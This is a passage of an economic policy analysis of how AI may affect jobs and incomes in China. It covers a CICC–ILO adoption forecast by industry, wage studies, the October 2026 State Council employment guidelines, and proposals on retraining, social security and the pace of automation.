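*How and when will AI impact the economy* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed forecast for China. Peng Wensheng, the optimist about demand in the previous section, wrote it with colleagues at CICC's research institute and two ILO economists, including Ernst. They start from the idea that firms will adopt AI for a task once it costs less than the people who do it.

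The economists divided all work into 16 basic tasks, ranging from heavy lifting and processing text to persuading customers and nursing. CICC's industry analysts then estimated how workers in each of 19 industries divide their time between these tasks. The economists used experts' forecasts to project when AI could do each task and how much it would cost for AI to do an hour's worth of human work. These projections accounted for equipment, training and a delay of two to four years before full deployment. In the model, AI takes over a task throughout an industry as soon as this cost falls below the industry's hourly labour cost.

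High-wage industries therefore adopt AI earlier. If an hour of work by AI costs 40 yuan, a firm that pays workers 50 yuan an hour will switch, but one that pays 30 will wait. In the forecast, machines take over heavy lifting in finance in 2025 and in hotels and restaurants only in 2037. The early date makes little difference in finance, which involves hardly any heavy lifting.

| Industry | AI's share of 2024 working time in 2026 (%) | In 2030 (%) | In 2050 (%) |
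|---|---|---|---|
| Resource processing | 24.9 | 38.8 | 70.2 |
| Mining | 24.4 | 27.1 | 68.0 |
| Information services | 8.7 | 14.8 | 44.5 |
| Finance | 5.5 | 14.4 | 39.7 |
| Equipment manufacturing | 0 | 11.8 | 51.7 |
| Transport and logistics | 0 | 14.3 | 84.9 |
| Wholesale and retail | 0 | 10.4 | 28.3 |
| Hotels and restaurants | 0 | 0 | 17.5 |

These percentages are shares of working time, not forecasts of unemployment. In the model, people whose tasks disappear move to tasks that AI does badly or expensively, such as management, persuasion and care. Demand for that work grows because the tasks complement each other. If AI makes one task 10% cheaper relative to the others, firms use only about 5% more of it, so they have money left to spend elsewhere. The economists project that AI will add about 7.1 trillion yuan to China's GDP by 2030 and 21.8 trillion by 2035. They don't model whether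 a redundant miner would become a nurse, or how long that would take.

The forecast supports Gong's view that AI affects both manual and office work, and that it replaces some workers while raising demand for others. It gives much less support to the claim that substitution is already spreading quickly to skilled workers. In the forecast, substitution starts with physical work in mining and resource processing, and most industries change little before 2028.

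But the dates for office work look too late. The time shares and adoption dates together imply that AI will take over ordinary reading and writing in finance only in about 2035, and in information services a year later. The underlying Chinese report came out in June 2024, and AI has improved a great deal since. The economists give proving a theorem as an example of planning work that people will keep until 2050, but AI systems were already proving theorems in 2026. The date for driving also seems late. The forecast puts most of the jump in transport in 2047, while Xinhua describes robotaxis that already carry passengers in Beijing under remote supervision. Evidence from 2026 therefore makes Gong's concern about office workers more plausible than this forecast suggests.

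### Who gains and who loses

Gong argues that AI affects incomes unequally because access to digital infrastructure and training is unequal. People with good access to both can use AI to do more valuable work, while others compete with it. The labour market then splits, with well-paid jobs at the top, insecure ones at the bottom and fewer in between. Lu and Gui (2025), in *人工智能技术对我国就业及收入的影响分析*, similarly expect that AI will raise efficiency but will very probably widen income gaps, and that it will make work harder for vulnerable groups to find.

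Cai is most worried about young people, whose entry-level skills AI makes less valuable, and about older workers who struggle with the technology. More education alone won't solve the problem for the young, because the junior posts that well-trained graduates look for may no longer exist.

The wage evidence is less gloomy, though it covers an earlier period. In *AI and Labor Market Outcomes*, Fang, Lin and Liu (2026) combined 1.6 million AI-related job advertisements with a national household survey for 2016–2022. In cities where AI hiring grew by 1,000 advertisements, wages rose by about 0.2–0.3%. Women's wages rose by about 0.5–0.7%, while men saw no measurable gain. The women's gains came mostly in service jobs that needed fewer specialised skills, which doesn't fit the view that AI rewards only the highly skilled.

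Wages rose in the main clusters of AI companies, such as those around Beijing and Shanghai, but there was no detectable effect elsewhere. The study measures demand for people with AI skills rather than the use of AI to replace people, and its wage data end just as generative AI arrived.

*人工智能、人力资本结构与灵活用工*, a study of job advertisements from 2014 to 2024 by Liu, Zhang and Tian, is closer to Gong's concerns. It examines how exposure to AI affects companies' demand for flexible workers, meaning people without a standard employment contract. When exposure rose by one standard deviation, the flexible share of hiring rose by 1.13 percentage points. AI made some tasks simpler and more standardised, so companies could give them to less skilled flexible workers. They hired fewer full-time staff with little education or experience, and more flexible workers from similar backgrounds. Their labour costs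 fell and their profit margins rose.

Gong's count of jobs created and destroyed doesn't capture declines in job quality. The article lists platform work among the new forms of employment that AI creates, and later describes gaps in platform workers' protection. If a company replaces a full-time clerk with a flexible worker who uses AI, total employment stays the same, but the new job is probably less secure and may not come with the same social insurance.

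## Retraining, social security and the pace of adoption

Gong Piming wants China to go ahead with AI while preparing for the job losses it may cause. Nearly every proposal in Gong's November 2025 article has a counterpart in the guidelines that the State Council General Office published on 23 October 2026, but the guidelines are weakest on the proposals that would cost the government most. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) lists 18 tasks in six areas: job creation, employment-friendly adoption, digital skills, employment services, labour and social security protections, and the monitoring of risks.

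| Gong's proposal | Closest measure in the October 2026 guidelines |
|---|---|
| A monitoring platform with early warning | Monitoring and early warning, a special survey, and risk assessments for some AI projects |
| Lifelong skills accounts with micro-credentials | AI training, university "micro-majors" and skills certificates, but no accounts |
| Training subsidies and re-employment incentives | Career guidance, training, job referrals and help with starting a business |
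| Better unemployment benefits | Full and prompt payment of existing benefits |
| Social security that covers flexible workers | Encouragement to join the urban employees' pension scheme, and a wider pilot of injury cover |
| Calibrated automation in manufacturing | Caution over the scope, intensity and pace of AI in labour-intensive industries |

The call for better unemployment benefits came slightly later than the rest, in remarks that Xinhua published in January 2026.

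### Spotting job losses early

Gong's monitoring platform would track AI's effects by region, industry and occupation, and forecast where jobs are at risk. Departments would share its warnings and respond with subsidies, assistance and training. Suppose job advertisements for call-centre staff at one city's banks fall by a third in six months while those banks are installing AI hotlines. The labour bureau could ask the banks about their plans and open training places before any layoffs.

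The threshold for acting is hard to set, because money goes to occupations that are only having an ordinary bad year if it is low, and help arrives after people have lost their jobs if it is high. The platform would also need data on vacancies, because firms often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone.

The General Office has ordered a special survey of AI's effect on employment, which could supply some of this evidence. According to the *Securities Times* digest *事关AI，国务院办公厅重磅发布* (2026), the survey will track how far AI has spread, which jobs it creates and replaces, and how demand for skills is changing. Universities and research institutes are to host new centres to study AI and employment.

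The guidelines also require officials to assess the employment risk of some AI projects in advance. In fields where the state controls market entry, officials reviewing a project that could cause a large employment shock must assess that risk at the same time, and departments must arrange help for people who need to change jobs. In other fields, officials assess projects "in light of actual conditions", which leaves them a lot of discretion.

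Chen Bing and Ni Lebing (2026), in the Yicai commentary *AI技术过度应用如何冲击就业*, argue that the authorities still need to decide which projects to assess, what data to use, what triggers action and what a company must then do. They would look at whether a project's technology improves output and working conditions rather than judge it by headcount alone, because a company is not necessarily more advanced for shedding staff or better for keeping them.

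### Training and skills accounts

Gong's lifelong skills account would link a worker's learning, certificates and employment in one national system. A short course would earn a micro-credential, which is a certificate for a small set of skills, and a "credit bank" would let the worker add these up over time. The account only helps if employers trust the certificates. A laid-off accounts clerk might take a course in checking AI-processed invoices, go back to work, and two years later combine that credit with others in data analysis.

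Gong's article does not explain who would pay for the courses. Farquharson reports that under other Chinese proposals, the state, employers and employees would all pay into the accounts. This would suit someone with a stable job better than a courier, who may have no employer to contribute.

The government already subsidises a great deal of training. A national campaign through 2027 is meant to train more than 30 million people, according to Xinhua. According to Huanqiu, the 2026 target was more than 10 million subsidised enrolments, so a person who takes three courses is counted three times. Even 30 million different people would be only about 4% of China's workers. The guidelines add more AI courses, aimed especially at young people such as recent graduates, migrant workers and the unemployed.

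The government does not appear to have published results showing how many trainees found better jobs or kept the ones they had. Enrolment figures don't measure this, and even a high employment rate among trainees would be weak evidence that the training helped without a comparison with similar people who had no training, since some trainees would have found work anyway.

### Income between jobs

Chinese provinces set unemployment benefits below the local minimum wage, so a laid-off office worker can lose most of their income. The better benefits Gong proposes would give such a person time to retrain or look for a suitable job. The re-employment incentives would instead reward a quick return to work. Gong doesn't specify amounts or a design, but one scheme could pay a worker who is entitled to twelve months of benefits and finds a job after four part of the benefits for the remaining eight.

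The guidelines promise eligible workers only the benefits they are already due. They offer extra help to people displaced by AI, but it is hard to say who counts, since people can also lose their jobs to AI at companies that never used it. In a *China Education Daily* commentary, *有效减缓人工智能应用就业替代影响* (2026), a Renmin University professor suggests going further with income support during the transition.

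China also pays companies to avoid layoffs. Under a 2025 notice from three government departments, *关于延续实施失业保险稳岗惠民政策措施的通知*, companies with few or no layoffs could reclaim up to 30% of the previous year's unemployment insurance contributions if they were large, and up to 60% if they were small or medium-sized. Workers who earned a skills certificate could also claim a subsidy.

The refund is small compared with what a company can save by replacing people. A medium-sized company with 200 workers who each earn 8,000 yuan a month has an annual wage bill of 19.2 million yuan. At a combined contribution rate of 1%, the company and its workers pay 192,000 yuan a year into unemployment insurance, so the largest possible refund is about 115,000 yuan. Replacing two workers would save 192,000 yuan a year in wages, before the cost of the AI. The company could replace them and still get the refund, because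 the rules allow a layoff rate up to the government's unemployment target. At a target of 5.5%, that is 11 people.

Flexible workers are in a weaker position because most have no unemployment insurance. Gong wants social security to cover them better. Under the guidelines, officials are to encourage flexible workers to join the urban employees' pension scheme and to expand a pilot that insures platform workers against injuries at work.

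Flexible workers pay more than employees to join the same pension scheme, and encouraging them to join doesn't change that. On a contribution base of 5,000 yuan a month, an employee typically pays 8%, or 400 yuan, and the employer adds 16%, or 800 yuan. A flexible worker usually pays 20%, or 1,000 yuan, alone. Many will reasonably decide they need the money now. The injury pilot is more promising in this respect because the platforms pay for it.

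Gong also wants lawmakers to clarify when a platform worker counts as an employee, which could make the platform share more of these costs. The General Office calls for research into workers' rights when people work alongside machines, and for action against algorithms that discriminate or violate workers' privacy and right to rest, but it has not gone as far as Gong.

### How fast to automate

Gong proposes to "scientifically calibrate" automation in manufacturing but gives no target or method. The basic argument for this is that automating more slowly can avoid dismissals, even if the same number of jobs are eventually automated. Suppose a factory has 1,000 workers, of whom 80 retire or leave each year, and it wants to automate 400 jobs. Doing so in one year would mean dismissing 320 people, but spreading it over five years would require no dismissals if the factory can move workers between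 jobs.

The factory gives up some savings in the meantime and may lose orders to a faster competitor. It also hires nobody for those jobs for five years, which leaves fewer openings for young people looking for work.

The General Office applies the idea beyond manufacturing. It wants to carefully control the scope, intensity and pace of AI in labour-intensive industries, and to prioritise AI where workers are scarce or the work is dangerous. It does not list the labour-intensive industries, but light manufacturing, textiles, foreign trade and construction are likely candidates. The State Council's employment plan of June 2026 had already promised to stabilise jobs in those sectors, according to Reuters' *China issues five year employment plan vows to keep job market stable*.

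Chinese commentators are keen to deny that this means slowing AI down. *Beijing Daily*'s *应对人工智能就业冲击务必要“早一步”* (2026) interprets "easing" displacement as helping workers prepare earlier, without delaying the technology. Farquharson's view that officials are calling for slower adoption better fits the clause on labour-intensive industries, since controlling the pace there must sometimes mean slowing it. But the State Council (2025) opinions on AI Plus promote faster adoption in almost every industry and set a target of over 90% use of new AI devices and agents by 2030. Local officials therefore have a numerical target for adoption but only a general instruction to be careful about jobs.

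The guidelines also encourage companies to try an "unemployment buffer period", in which they warn affected workers before a large AI rollout and help them move to other jobs. The period is voluntary, and the General Office sets no minimum length. The courts constrain companies more firmly. Chen and Ni describe a case that a Hangzhou court publicised in April 2026, in which a financial technology company decided that AI could do a quality inspector's work. The company offered the inspector a different post at lower pay, and dismissed them when they refused. The court found the dismissal illegal, and the company had to pay more than 260,000 yuan. Rulings like this give companies a reason to plan transfers carefully, though they do little for people on flexible contracts.

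### Did the Academy shape the policy?

Much of the overlap between Gong's article and the guidelines comes from earlier official documents, so it is weak evidence of influence. According to Geopolitechs, the AI Plus opinions of August 2025 already called for more AI training, stronger assessment of employment risks and a shift of innovation resources towards job creation. They also called for the scientific calibration of automation in manufacturing, which Gong's article repeats almost word for word. Gong cites the opinions and begins with a call from the Party's Central Committee for better monitoring and early warning.

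Other officials were working from the same texts. Hunan province put employment risk assessments into its AI plan in October 2025, a month before Gong's article. By January 2026 the human resources ministry had promised a policy document on AI and employment. The guidelines' training clauses do not mention the skills account, one of Gong's more distinctive proposals.

The Academy could still have contributed privately. Xinhua reports that development and reform departments and human resources departments share responsibility for coordinating the guidelines, so the NDRC has a direct role in carrying them out.

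Wang Ruomeng, deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high-tech development, gave the clearest statement of the NDRC's own position at a press conference on 3 November 2026. Caixin reports that Wang promised stronger monitoring and early warning of job displacement. Wang also said social security should adapt to changes in the structure of employment and the way people work, with a basic safety net and broad coverage. These priorities are close to Gong's, but the reported remarks include no budget, benefit level or deadline.

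Wang spoke mainly about extending AI Plus. Zhu Yanran (2026) reports in Yicai's *密切关注人工智能对就业影响，发改委明确应对举措* that the first targets for new applications are mining, work at height, disaster rescue and other dangerous or exhausting work. Starting with these jobs makes it easier to promote AI and protect workers at the same time, but it doesn't settle what to do about jobs in call centres or accounts departments.

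In Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026), Wei Qijia, a researcher at the NDRC's State Information Center, proposes regulating unnecessary job displacement that brings no corresponding benefit to society. Chen and Ni describe what may be an example in customer service, where some companies judge their chatbots by how many callers they keep away from human staff and ignore whether the problem was solved. These companies save on wages, but their customers spend longer complaining. A regulator would still find it hard to distinguish such cases from automation that starts badly and later improves.

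### Money and time

Many of the Chinese economists in Farquharson's October 2026 survey doubt that the government has the institutions or the money for widespread retraining and broader social security. More gig workers would make wider coverage more urgent and more expensive. One economist warns that social security reform could take ten to twenty years. By then, job losses and weak demand could have reinforced each other long enough to entrench falling prices.

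Zhang Jie, an economist at Renmin University, is more confident. In *Beijing Daily*'s *防范对劳动力市场产生短期巨大冲击* (2026), Zhang argues that the state can regulate the pace of AI, adjust what universities teach and rely on growing services such as tourism to absorb workers. In Zhang's view, if the technology and industry change gradually, people can move between industries and the risks remain manageable. This supports regulating the pace of adoption to allow time for reforms, but Zhang doesn't explain who would pay for them in the meantime.

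The government could raise unemployment benefits or lengthen training courses within existing programmes much sooner than it could redesign pensions. It would still have to fund these changes, and higher benefits would not reach people outside the insurance system.

Farquharson finds that funding proposals mostly build on value-added tax (VAT), which already provides much of the government's revenue. The state collects VAT on a product whether people or machines made it. But consumers bear much of the cost, which is awkward when household demand is already weak.

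Another idea is a "robot tax". Suppose AI can do an hour's work for 40 yuan, and a 20% tax raises the cost to 48 yuan. A company that pays its workers 45 yuan an hour will now keep them, so the tax protects their jobs but raises no revenue. A company that pays 60 yuan will still automate and pay 8 yuan in tax for each hour of AI work. In both cases, the tax makes upgrading production less attractive, which is why Chinese economists are cautious about it.

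The version of the tax in Farquharson's survey would target monopoly profits from AI. In principle, a tax on profits above a normal return is less likely to discourage ordinary factories from buying useful machines. But tax officials would have to distinguish monopoly profits from the reward for successful innovation, and profits due to AI from other profits.

### What jobs would people retrain for?

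Retraining also depends on decent jobs being available afterwards. State policy promotes work as data annotators, who label the material used to train AI, and as AI trainers. The guidelines encourage central and western regions to take on data annotation, while the east develops the core AI industry. Farquharson reports complaints on social media about low pay, repetitive tasks, poor career prospects and certificates that employers don't value. Unhappy people are more likely to post, so the complaints can't show how common these problems are, but they are a reason to publish trainees' later earnings.

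The state supports AI content creation with grants and subsidies, but short AI-made dramas already face oversupply and a backlash from viewers. Young people question whether work in AI video production is stable or whether further automation will replace them too.

The better jobs may be growing quickly. New AI-related advertisements on the recruitment platform Maimai rose by 789%, from an unstated base, in the first seven months of 2026, according to Xinhua's *China to launch initiative to boost employment amid AI advances* (2026). A second platform found particularly strong demand for engineers. Chen and Ni cite a 455% rise in posts related to AI agents after the 2026 Spring Festival, while demand for some junior office workers kept shrinking. The new jobs may be in different places from the shrinking ones and need different people.

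### Cai Fang's larger safety net

Cai Fang's proposals of June 2026 go much further than Gong's. In the article that Guo and Jia translate, Cai argues that the government should be the main funder of lifelong training. Courses should last longer, and there should be no arbitrary limit on how often someone can retrain. Cai regards education and training as essential public services for the whole population. Cai also wants public policy to encourage innovations that create jobs. A company that replaces workers gains immediately, while the benefits of creating jobs often come later and go to society as a whole. Companies will therefore invest too little in creating jobs unless the government shares some of those benefits with them in advance.

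Cai also proposes raising incomes directly. China would gradually move from minimum wages towards living wages, which cover a reasonable standard of living. It would expand the minimum living allowance for poor households, drawing on the idea of a universal basic income. The pension scheme for rural residents and urban residents without an employee pension would become a basic pension for all older people, with no contributions required.

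Gong would direct help to the groups AI harms most. Cai thinks these groups will become harder to identify, because nobody can be sure which education or skills will protect a job. Lower eligibility thresholds would avoid much of that problem and also help people whose employers never used AI. The guidelines contain nothing comparable. Their clause on income distribution mostly covers better pay systems for AI staff, highly qualified specialists and skilled workers.

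The obvious objection to Cai's plan is its cost. Cai gives no amounts, but an extra 500 yuan a month for 300 million older people would cost 1.8 trillion yuan a year, or roughly 1.3% of China's GDP. Recipients would spend some of that money on companies' products, which is useful if the main danger is weak demand. A living wage is less clearly helpful, because it could also make AI cheaper relative to low-paid workers and lead employers to replace them sooner. Cai wants social security to expand gradually, so the warning about reforms that take ten to twenty years applies to this plan at least as much as to Gong's.
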